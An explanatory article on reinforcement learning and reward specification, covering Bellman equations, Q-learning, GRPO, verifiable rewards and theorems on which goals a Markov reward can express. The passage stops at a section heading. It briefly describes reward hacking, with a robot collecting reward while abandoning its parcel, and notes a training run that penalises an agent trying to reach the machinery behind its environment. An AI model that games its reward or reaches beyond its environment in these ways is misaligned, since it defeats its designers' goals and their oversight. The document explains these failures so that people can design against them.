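# Reinforcement learning and the problem of specifying complex goals

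## How reinforcement learning trains an agent to pursue a goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error. Everything that responds to the agent's actions is called the environment. After each action, or at the end of a task, a rule called the reward function produces a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. Researchers have used the method to play board games, steer stratospheric balloons and control robots. In the 2020s, developers also began using it to make language models better at mathematics, programming and long tasks on a computer.

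Of the other main branches of machine learning, supervised learning needs a correct answer for every training example, and unsupervised learning looks for structure in data without answers. Reinforcement learning needs a way to rate what the agent did. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the designer can write this rating without knowing how to solve the problem, so the agent's ability isn't limited to the designer's. However, the rating has to capture everything the designer wants, because nothing else in training determines what counts as success.

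### States, policies and returns

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, written π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s.

A standard textbook example is a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to its base and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery dies during a search, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. That −3 is the only thing in the system that represents the nuisance of a stranded robot. If the designer had set it to −0.1, the best policy might well have been to search until the battery died and rely on rescues to recharge it.

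A Markov decision process formalizes this picture. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′|s,a) of each next state s′ given the present state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s,a), and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the designer has to include in the state any history that affects what happens next. In chess, for example, the positions of the pieces are not enough, because a king that has already moved may no longer castle. The state also has to record whether each king has moved.

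Reinforcement learning conventionally treats the reward computation as part of the environment, even when a robot's own hardware performs it. This is because the agent includes only what it can change at will, and a reward it could set at will would not define a task.

What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards usually counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

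When the discount factor γ is 0, only the next reward matters. As γ approaches 1, the agent gives more weight to later rewards. As a rule of thumb, it looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, or roughly 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no natural end. Because both the environment and the policy can be random, training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over all the ways an episode can go. The reward hypothesis is the claim that every goal can be expressed this way.

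### Values in a corridor of three cells

The value function V(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows its policy from there. A state can therefore have a high value even if it gives no immediate reward.

For example, an agent might be in a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, with a wall to the left of A and an exit to the right of C. It can step left or right. Going through the exit earns 1 and ends the episode, every other step earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent that steps right from C gets the reward immediately, so C has value 1. From B the reward comes one step later, so B has value 0.9. From A it comes two steps later, so A has value 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

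The same numbers follow without any counting of steps. Take γ out of everything after the first reward:

G = r₁ + γ(r₂ + γr₃ + …) = r₁ + γG′

Here G′ is the return from the next state onwards. Averaging both sides gives the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = E( r + γV(s′) )

E stands for the expected value over the actions the policy may choose and the states that may follow. For an agent that always steps right, the corridor yields three short equations, in which the exit itself has value 0 because no reward comes after it:

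- V(C) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1
- V(B) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

Each value depends only on its neighbour. In larger problems this saves an enormous amount of work, since nobody has to enumerate complete paths.

To choose between actions the agent needs a slightly finer quantity, Q(s,a): the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. This obeys a Bellman equation of its own, with a maximum over the next action in place of an average:

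Q(s,a) = E( r + γ max Q(s′,a′) )

From B, a step right is worth 0.9 and a step left is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. An agent that picks the step with the larger value in every state behaves optimally without looking further ahead, because each value already accounts for future rewards.

If γ is 1, all three cells are worth 1, and an agent that wanders the corridor for an hour before leaving gets the same total reward as one that walks straight out. This gives the agent no incentive to leave quickly. A designer who wants a quick exit could add a reward of −1 for every step spent in the corridor.

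### Q-learning, credit and exploration

Solving the Bellman equations directly requires the transition probabilities, which designers seldom have. Q-learning manages without them. It keeps a table of estimates for Q and corrects one entry after each step the agent takes:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α( r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) )

The part in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and what one more step of experience suggests, and α sets how much of the gap to close. Start with every estimate at 0 and α at 0.5, and let the agent walk from A straight to the exit. The steps from A to B and from B to C change nothing, because they pay 0 and lead to cells whose estimates are still 0. The step through the exit pays 1:

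Q(C, right) ← 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0.5

On the second walk, the step from B to C again gives no reward, but C now has an estimate of 0.5, so Q(B, right) rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The estimate for A first rises on the third walk, to about 0.10. Over many walks, the estimates for stepping right from A, B and C approach 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

Q-learning handles credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions earned a delayed reward, by gradually passing value estimates backwards from the exit. Three walks are enough for these estimates to reach the start of the corridor. In a board game of 200 moves with a result only at the end, a good early move and a blunder in the middle lead to the same result, so the agent needs a very large number of games to tell them apart.

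Roy notes that Q-learning reaches the best values as long as the agent keeps updating every pair of state and action. An agent that always takes the best action it knows of may not meet this condition. Suppose the wall at A is replaced with a second door that gives a reward of 0.2, and the agent starts in A and happens to try this door first. Its estimate for stepping left is now 0.1, while its estimate for stepping right is still 0. The agent will therefore keep using the near door and never learn that the far exit is worth 0.81.

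Agents usually explore by acting at random on a small fraction of steps, which sacrifices some reward each time. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length, so no agent can try them all. Roy reports that no single balance between exploring and exploiting suits every environment. Practitioners find a workable balance by experiment.

### Why games came first

A table works for three cells, but an Atari game has far more possible screens than any computer could list. Deep reinforcement learning therefore replaces the table with a neural network, which can estimate values for states that did not come up in training. Neural networks had already learned to play backgammon in the 1990s. DQN, short for deep Q-network, drew wide attention in the 2010s. It learned to play Atari games from raw pixels, using essentially the update above.

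Two additions kept DQN's training stable. DQN stored past steps in a buffer and trained on random samples from it, rather than on runs of nearly identical frames. It also used an older copy of the network to compute the target of each update, so that the target did not change every time the network did. In 2016 a program surpassed the best human player at Go for the first time.

Atari games and Go have built-in scoring, which most human work lacks. Atari games show points on the screen, and the rules of Go determine who has won. Researchers did not have to define what playing well means, and the agents could lose millions of games without harming anyone.

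Even in chess, a designer who finds a single reward at the end of the game too sparse may add points for captured pieces and end up with an agent that captures pieces but loses. Adding intermediate rewards like these is known as reward shaping.

### Adjusting the policy directly

Q-learning derives a policy by comparing the values of actions. This is difficult when the actions are continuous, such as the voltage applied to a robot's motor, because the agent would have to compare infinitely many of them. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly. A network outputs the probabilities of the actions, and the agent uses them to play out an episode. Training then changes the network's parameters θ to make the actions it took more probable if the return was above average and less probable if it was below.

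The mathematics is short. Let p(τ) be the probability of a whole episode τ under the current policy, and G(τ) its return. The expected return J is the sum of p(τ)G(τ) over all possible episodes. The gradient of J is the direction in which a small change to θ raises J fastest, and since ∇p = p∇log p, it comes to:

∇J = E( G(τ) ∇log p(τ) )

The probability of an episode is a product of three kinds of factor: the chance of the starting state, the environment's transition probabilities, and the policy's action probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on θ, so the others vanish:

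∇J = E( G(τ) Σ ∇log π(a|s) )

The sum runs over the steps of the episode. The formula no longer contains a description of the environment, so sampling episodes and scoring them is enough to estimate the gradient.

Subtracting a baseline from the returns lets the update favor actions that do better than average. Suppose that an agent has two actions, which lead to returns of 10 and 12. If the update is weighted by those raw returns, it raises the probability of whichever action the agent took, and the better action becomes dominant only slowly, through small differences over many samples. Subtracting a baseline of 11 changes the weights to −1 and +1. This makes the gradient estimate less noisy. It doesn't change the estimate's average, because the action probabilities always sum to 1, so a constant weight on all of them cancels out. An action's advantage is its return minus the baseline, which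 measures how much better or worse it did than expected.

### Eight answers to one question

When developers apply this to a language model, the model is the policy. The state is the prompt together with the text so far, and an action is the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years the usual algorithm, trains a second network to predict values and supply the baseline, which is expensive when the first network is already very large. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek removed the second network. Their method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which they introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples several answers to the same question and uses the group's own average as the baseline:

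Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem eight times, and a checker gives 1 to the two correct answers and 0 to the six wrong ones. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. The update makes every token of the correct answers more probable, with a weight of 1.73, and every token of the wrong answers less probable, with a weight of 0.58. To keep the changes gradual, training caps how far one update can move a token's probability and often adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

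The weights depend on how many of the eight answers succeed:

| Correct answers out of eight | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

The empty rows at the top and bottom matter a good deal in practice. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that for right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation scales the update a question produces, so an evenly split group changes the model most and a unanimous group does not change it at all. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, about two in three groups of eight contain no correct answer and produce no update. On a collection of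 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of groups that produce no update at 44%. This is the same exploration problem as in the corridor, because a model that never finds a right answer has nothing to reinforce.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions that are very hard or very easy for the model. Some developers therefore leave the division out. In the example, the advantages are then +0.75 and −0.25, and training raises the plain success rate. The five training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) omit the division. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, the version with the division improved on the hardest questions, while the version without it stalled on them.

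Credit assignment is cruder in GRPO than in the corridor. In its basic form, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. The difficulty grows when a model searches, reads and runs programs over many turns before it finishes. *Clearing the FoG* (2026), which trains agents to retrieve evidence, explains that if only the final turn is rewarded for finding the evidence, turns that found something receive the same return as turns that found nothing, so the update treats them alike. It therefore rewards each turn for the evidence it retrieves. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) keeps a single outcome reward for the whole session but weights the steps of successful sessions, so that a poor intermediate step receives less credit for the success.

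### Only the number arrives

In all these methods, the reward enters the update as a multiplier, and the algorithm receives only the number, not the reasons for it. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* describes one run, on the use of software tools, in which the reward is roughly the share c of required criteria that the agent meets. An unrequested side effect changes the reward to 0.25c − 0.25, and an attempt to reach the machinery behind the environment sets it to −0.25. An agent that meets no criteria and alters a record nobody asked it to touch therefore scores −0.25, the same as an agent that tries to break into the system that runs the test. Within one group of attempts, both get the same advantage, even though a person reading the logs would see that one was a blunder and the other an attack.

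An agent can nevertheless learn a great deal from a reward that is only a number. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model, R1-Zero, that DeepSeek trained without first showing it any worked solutions. The reward depended on whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct or whether a program passed its test cases, with an added part for putting the reasoning between the right tags. It did not assess the reasoning itself. Over 10,400 training steps, with 16 sampled answers per question, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers grew longer, and the model began to check and revise its own work, although no part of the reward was for checking.

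The reward also did not depend on readability, and R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the successor model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

### Rewards from a checker

DeepSeek's reward is verifiable, meaning that an automatic check computes it, and training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This method extends the advantage of games to other tasks, with the check serving the purpose of the rules. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists suitable domains: mathematics, where software can compare expressions or verify a proof; code, which a program can run against tests; formal logic; factual questions with an entry in a database; and games. In the training loop described in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026),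 the current policy generates attempts, a program checks them, and the resulting rewards are used to update the policy, which then generates the next attempts.

By 2026 developers were running this loop on much more than competition problems. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the chip maker NVIDIA trained the model of that name in a single stage that covered work in a computer terminal, office tasks, software engineering, search, mathematics, science questions, safety and ordinary chat, with 16 attempts at each task. Such a stage needs many graders, the programs or models that assign the scores. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a set-up in which each prompt carries a label for its type of check, and a gateway sends the model's answer to the matching grader. The grader may be a sealed environment that runs software tests, a program that compares mathematical answers, or another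 language model that judges free-form text. Calling answers judged by a language model "verifiable" stretches the word, since the judge's assessment could itself be mistaken.

Writing the checks that determine an agent's reward has become a large part of the work of training it. *CodeMidas* (2026) automatically generates the tests used to reward a coding agent. *UI-Mate* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, requires at minimum that a task's checker return 0 on the agent's starting state and 1 on a reference state in which the task is done. Meeting this requirement shows only that the checker is right about two states out of an enormous number, so *UI-Mate* adds a separate stage to test whether the checker captures the instruction or merely agrees with the reference.

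How answers are scored also matters, even when everyone agrees on the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, to answer questions using a search tool. The share of answers that matched the reference exactly rose from 0.092 to between 0.271 and 0.307, depending on the reward. Surprisingly, the model produced the fewest exact matches when only exact matches were rewarded, and did better with partial credit for overlapping words. The paper suggests that the spread of rewards within each group explains this. That would fit the arithmetic of silent groups, since partial credit separates a near miss from a hopeless answer. But the paper does not establish this explanation, and the comparison covers only one model and three random seeds.

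Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) scores a model's attempts with a reward model trained on people's judgements. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls verifiable rewards an improvement on RLHF because they do not require those judgements. This advantage is limited to tasks where attempts can be checked. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA uses both methods and sends each attempt to a checker or a reward model, depending on the task.

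### The intended goal, the written reward and the learned goal

"The agent's goal" can mean three things, which may differ. The intended goal is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The reward as written is the function that produces the numerical rewards. The learned goal is what the trained agent's behaviour steers towards across the situations it meets. An agent can have a learned goal in this sense even if its network doesn't store one.

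According to Roy, the written reward tends to fall short of the intended goal because a designer checks that it favours the right behaviour only in the scenarios they imagine, while an agent exploring a large environment will reach circumstances the designer never pictured. The learned goal can differ from the written reward for a different reason. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward in the situations that came up, rather than copying the reward function into the policy, and several goals may fit that behaviour equally well.

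A designer wants a delivery robot in the corridor to take parcels to the street, and gives it a reward of 1 for crossing the exit line. A robot that drops its parcel in A and leaves without it still collects the full reward. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the intended goal. The designer notices and changes the rule so that the robot gets the reward only if the parcel crosses the line too. The robot now delivers every parcel, but the exit in its training corridor is always on the right. "Take the parcel to the exit" and "take the parcel to the right" therefore earned identical rewards in every episode and produced identical updates. In a building with the exit on the left, the robot may competently carry its parcel to a blank wall. This is goal misgeneralisation, and it can happen even though the reward was correct throughout. The new parcel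 rule does not prevent it, but training in corridors with exits at either end might. That varied training would not have stopped the robot from leaving parcels in A under the original rule.

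## Which goals a reward function can express

The designer of the delivery robot assumed that some reward function matched the intended goal and that the only difficulty was finding it. The general form of this assumption is the reward hypothesis. Richard Sutton, a co-author of the field's standard textbook, stated it in 2004 as the claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives.

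*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes a separate and bolder proposal that intelligence, with all its abilities, serves to maximise reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. Unlike the reward hypothesis, which is about the goals a reward can represent, this claim is about the abilities that grow out of pursuing one. Silver and colleagues expect very different rewards to produce much the same abilities. A kitchen robot would have to learn to see and handle utensils whether its reward was for cleanliness or for the user's praise. If that is right, an agent's skill is no evidence that its reward matches the intended goal. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) replied that important aspects of intelligence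 need several separate rewards.

### Five conditions on a goal

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly when the reward hypothesis is true. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is the sequence of everything the agent has observed and done. Because chance affects what happens, the ranking must also cover lotteries over histories. One policy is better than another if, from some point onwards, the histories it tends to produce rank higher.

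Four of the conditions come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. Here A, B and C are lotteries over histories, A ≿ B means A is at least as good as B, and pA + (1 − p)C is a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both |
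| Transitivity | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C |
| Independence | A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Continuity | If A ≿ B ≿ C, some p makes pA + (1 − p)C exactly as good as B |

A ranking meets these four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u that assigns a number to each history so that better lotteries have higher expected utility. After each step, the agent could receive as its reward the resulting change in the utility of the history so far, and these rewards would add up to the final utility. However, such a reward may depend on everything that has happened since the start, while standard algorithms use Markov reward functions, which depend only on the latest step.

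To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Let t·A stand for the lottery A with one extra step t placed in front of it. In terms of utilities, the condition is:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)( u(A) − u(B) )

Placing the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them, by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 that depends only on the step. It may not reverse the difference. The reward now follows in one line. Let B be the empty history, with utility 0, so that t·B is just the step t, and write r(t) for its utility:

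u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

This is the recursion for the return, G = r₁ + γG′, except that the discount can vary from step to step. A step with γ(t) = 0 ends an episode, because nothing after it counts. The converse also holds, so a goal has a Markov reward with discounts of this kind if and only if it meets all five conditions. The reward is unique up to scale. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the goal unchanged, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself.

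### Everyday goals that break the conditions

Completeness permits indifference between two options, but it fails when they are impossible to compare. A woman choosing between a job abroad and moving home to look after her father may find neither option better. She may not find them equally good either. If she did, an extra £100 a year in salary would make her prefer the job, and it doesn't.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that anyone who writes a reward function takes a side in an old dispute in ethics over whether values such as happiness and justice share a common measure. The other two "dogmas" are the field's habits of modelling environments rather than agents and of treating learning as a search that ends with a solution. The paper recommends dropping both habits, but advises researchers to keep using reward while recognizing what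 it commits them to and staying open to other ways of describing goals.

When David Abel presented *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Michael DeWeese defended reward by arguing that brains do have a common currency, roughly dopamine, which covers both a walk on the beach and eating an apple (Hadi, 2026). He added that apparent violations of the conditions might come from the shortcuts that a limited brain has to take. This may well be how people choose, but it doesn't show that their goals rank every pair of options. The woman will end up either abroad or at home, whether or not her aims favour one of them. Bowling and colleagues also separate goals from behaviour when they defend the hypothesis against evidence that people choose irrationally.

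Independence fails for some ordinary goals, such as those that set a limit on an average. Suppose a family wants to spend as little time cooking as possible, provided that its average health score for dinner does not fall below 0. A takeaway saves one hour and scores −1, while a home-cooked meal saves nothing and scores +1. Tossing a coin each evening to choose between them saves half an hour on average and scores 0, which is acceptable. Ordering a takeaway every evening scores −1, which is too low, so the family prefers the coin. Now suppose that a grandmother comes round and cooks on half of all evenings, chosen at random. If the family tosses the coin on the other evenings, it saves a quarter of an hour on average and scores +0.5. If it orders takeaways on those evenings, it saves half an hour and scores 0. Both plans are now acceptable, and the family prefers takeaways because they save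 more time. The grandmother cooks equally often under either plan, yet her visits have reversed the family's preference, which independence forbids. The numbers come from an example by Bowling and colleagues. The family's goal is reasonable, and engineers often set goals of this form, with one quantity to maximise and limits on others.

A hard limit can break continuity too. If a plan only just meets the limit, any mixture of it with a plan that violates the limit is unacceptable, so no odds make the mixture exactly as good as a mediocre but acceptable plan.

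Temporal indifference fails whenever the value of an action depends on what came before. Suppose a care robot has to give a patient one pill a day, in the morning or in the evening. Taken alone, an evening with the pill is better than an evening without it. But after a morning with the pill, an evening without it is better, because a second dose would be harmful. The difference in value between the two evenings has changed sign, and multiplying it by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot produce that change.

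### Tasks that no reward can separate

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had earlier found a similar limit with a different approach. They imagine a designer, Alice, who wants a certain behaviour from an agent, Bob, in a particular environment, and can communicate it only through a Markov reward. Her task can take one of three forms. The first is the set of policies she finds acceptable. The second is a ranking of policies, possibly partial, which lets her say that walking into a fire is worse than standing still even though neither reaches the goal. The third is a ranking of trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that an episode can produce, such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least the halfway point within twenty".

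For each form, Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have no Markov reward. Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent has to choose each action in exactly one state. The pill robot's task has this structure, with morning and evening as the states and giving or withholding the pill as the actions. The policies "morning only" and "evening only" are acceptable, while "both" and "neither" are not.

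Suppose some reward function makes both acceptable policies optimal. Since "morning only" gives the pill in the morning and "evening only" withholds it then, giving and withholding must both be optimal actions in the morning. By the same reasoning, both are optimal in the evening. With a Markov reward, whether an action is optimal in a state does not depend on what the agent chose in another state, so any combination of optimal actions is an optimal policy, including "both" and "neither".

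Alice's problem remains even if the acceptable policies no longer have to tie for first place and each only has to beat the two unacceptable ones. Let the reward for giving the pill be m in the morning and e in the evening, and let the reward for withholding it be 0. Over a day, the acceptable policies earn m and e, and the unacceptable ones earn m + e and 0. Both pairs have the same total, so the acceptable policies cannot both beat the unacceptable ones.

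A reward can still single out one good policy. For example, a reward of 1 for a morning pill and −1 for an evening pill makes "morning only" the unique best policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, confirm that any policy that picks a definite action in each state is optimal under some Markov reward. They consider this too weak a test, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. If the robot drops the morning pill, the reward of −1 still discourages it from giving one in the evening, and the patient gets no pill.

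### How common such tasks are

Abel and colleagues test whether a task has a suitable reward by using the fact that a policy's value is linear in the rewards. The value is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the reward for the pair times the discounted number of times the policy is expected to visit it. The expected visits depend on the policy and the environment but not on the rewards. Requiring one policy to have a higher value than another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and a standard solver can either find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or establish that none exist.

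Abel and colleagues ran this procedure on small random environments, usually with four states and three actions, which allow 81 policies. For each setting they drew 200 random tasks, each a set of acceptable policies, most often two. In nearly all settings, some tasks had no suitable reward function. The share with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, and it was higher when those policies only had to beat the rest and didn't also have to tie with each other. They warn that the trends may depend on the environments they chose. Designers also don't choose their goals at random, so the experiment shows that inexpressible tasks are common among possible tasks, but not how often a designer will want one.

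A second experiment tested Q-learning in a textbook grid containing a flag and a fire, where the agent's moves sometimes slip sideways. The acceptable policies were two very cautious ones that never step towards the fire. With a reward that the solver built for this task, the agent soon learned an acceptable policy. The usual reward of +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire suits a less cautious task, and with it the agent settled on slightly different behaviour.

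Even if a task can be expressed with a reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. Suppose a robot starts at random in one of two rooms and has to press button 1 in room 1 and button 2 in room 2. In one building, button 1 keeps the robot where it is and button 2 moves it to the other room, so a robot that presses the correct buttons ends up staying in room 1. A reward for being in room 1 teaches the task. In another building, the buttons have the opposite effects, so a robot that presses the correct buttons ends up staying in room 2. The reward there has to favour room 2 over room 1, so no single reward can teach the task in both buildings.

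The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state. If it could also depend on the action, a reward of 1 for each correct press would solve this example. Abel and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that similar cases exist for rewards that also depend on the action.

### Several objectives, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate ask the same question about three kinds of task that designers do want. They allow rewards that depend on the action, keep the discount factor fixed, and count a reward as expressing a task only if it ranks all policies correctly.

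The first kind has several objectives. A taxi company may want its vehicles to be safe, punctual and economical, with a reward for each. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can reproduce the company's ranking of policies only if that ranking follows from a fixed weighted sum of the separate rewards. Except in degenerate cases, such as when one objective decides everything, this excludes putting safety first and using punctuality only to break ties. It also excludes judging a policy by its worst score, and maximising punctuality subject to a minimum level of safety. In a given environment, a large enough weight on safety can still pick out the same best policy as "safety first", but it will not rank all the other policies in the same way.

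Risk aversion is a separate problem. An agent that maximises expected return prefers an even chance of 11 or nothing to a guaranteed 5, because the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model a more cautious agent by applying a curve that flattens out, such as a square root, to the total. The guaranteed 5 then has a utility of about 2.24, and the gamble an expected utility of about 1.66. But under a square root, a reward of 4 adds 2 to the utility of an agent that has nothing and only about 0.83 to that of an agent that already has 4. The reward for the same step would therefore have to depend on what the agent had already earned. Skalse and Abate prove that when γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce any of the standard risk-averse curves across all possible trajectories.

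In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues list risk-averse utilities among the things a single reward can represent. This seems to contradict Skalse and Abate, but the two papers make different assumptions. Silver and colleagues allow the environment to generate the reward from the entire history, while Skalse and Abate restrict it to the latest step.

Some attitudes to risk cannot be expressed even by a reward that depends on the agent's whole history. In one version of the Allais paradox, many people prefer a guaranteed £3,000 to an 80% chance of £4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of £4,000 to a 25% chance of £3,000. Each option in the second choice is a 25% chance of getting the matching option from the first, and otherwise nothing, so these preferences violate the independence axiom.

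Skalse and Abate call their third kind of task modal, because it concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start". The agent never has to return, but it must not go through a door that locks behind it. For any one building, a designer can list the places from which there is no way back and penalise entering them, but the list will be different for another building. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward expresses such a task in every environment, unless what the agent could do makes no real difference to the task. Listing the dead ends also requires a map, which reinforcement learning does not otherwise need.

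### Giving the agent a memory

Defenders of the reward hypothesis can answer many of these examples well by putting the relevant history into the state. For the pill robot, the state would record whether the patient has had today's pill. Giving a pill would earn 1 if the patient has not had one and −1 otherwise. "Morning only" and "evening only" would then both earn 1, while "both" and "neither" would earn 0. A robot that drops the morning pill would also have a reason to give one in the evening.

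The same method works for another of Abel and colleagues' inexpressible tasks, "always move in the same direction" on a grid. If the state is only the agent's position, a reward that makes all four directions optimal in every cell also makes every zigzag optimal. If the state includes the last move, a penalty of −1 for each change of direction expresses the task.

Recording past moves in the state enlarges the state space. If the agent has four possible moves, recording the last one roughly quadruples the number of states, which is manageable. Recording the last twenty multiplies it by 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, and the agent would hardly ever visit the same state twice. The designer therefore has to decide which past information the state should include.

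A reward machine is a compact way to do this. It is a small automaton that reads events as they happen, moves between a few internal states and outputs the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives the example of a mining task in which the agent has to collect ore and take it to a marketplace, where gold earns 1 and platinum earns 1.1. Doing things in the wrong order or stepping on a trap earns nothing. The machine's internal state records what the agent is carrying, which its position at the marketplace does not reveal. *DeepDFA* (2026) explains that combining the machine's state with the environment's state makes the reward Markov again, so ordinary algorithms apply. The mining paper extends the classical reward machine because it outputs fixed numbers and cannot represent noisy rewards.

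Temporal logic lets the designer write the task as a formula instead. Its operators include "always" and "eventually", so the core of the mining task becomes "always avoid traps, and eventually hold ore and after that eventually reach the marketplace". Software can translate such formulas into an automaton that tracks progress. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares such "goal languages" by what they can express and how easy they are to compute with. It classes temporal logic as more expressive than Markov reward and still compatible with methods based on the Bellman equation. Reward programs, which compute the reward with arbitrary code, are also more expressive than Markov reward.

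Giving an agent memory fixes failures of temporal indifference, but it does not make incomparable options comparable or turn a limit on an average into a sum of rewards. Linear temporal logic, the usual temporal logic, cannot express modal tasks because its formulas describe only what happens, not what could have happened. Other logics can describe possibilities. For constraints, strict priorities and some forms of risk aversion, researchers have built algorithms that do not reduce the goal to a single reward.

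### From existence to a written reward

For goals that meet the five conditions, the theorem guarantees that a reward exists, but a person still has to produce it. The simplest construction gives the agent a reward of 1 for the right action in each state. This requires the designer to know those actions in advance, when reinforcement learning is meant to find them. Abel and colleagues' solver needs a full description of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies.

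Bowling and colleagues give a procedure for building a reward function from preferences alone. It sorts all histories of one step and all those that repeat a step twice, then finds the odds at which each is as good as a gamble between the best and the worst. The computation is fast, but someone has to supply the preferences. For a robot with ten actions and a million possible observations, there are about 20 million histories to sort, which takes roughly half a billion comparisons, and a camera can produce far more than a million different images. In practice, designers write down a few terms that seem to matter and weight them by judgement, or train a model on a small sample of people's preferences.

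## Writing a reward function for a goal with many parts

The simplest reward for a delivery robot is 1 when the parcel arrives and 0 at every other step. A reward given only on success is called sparse. It matches the goal closely, but an untrained robot rarely receives it. If the route has ten junctions with three ways out of each, a robot that chooses at random gets all ten right about once in 59,000 attempts, and it learns nothing from the failures. A dense reward gives feedback along the way, for example for every metre the robot moves closer to the destination. The robot then learns sooner, but the designer is now rewarding something other than delivery.

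In their textbook, Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that practitioners seldom follow this advice, because sparse rewards are hard to learn from. The textbook itself departs from it in one place, by adding a bonus for exploration. With a dense reward, the rewards for intermediate steps can add up to more than the reward for the goal. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a robot footballer that earns a reward for scoring and a smaller one for getting the ball. If it can get the ball often enough, the smaller rewards can outweigh the reward for scoring.

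### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

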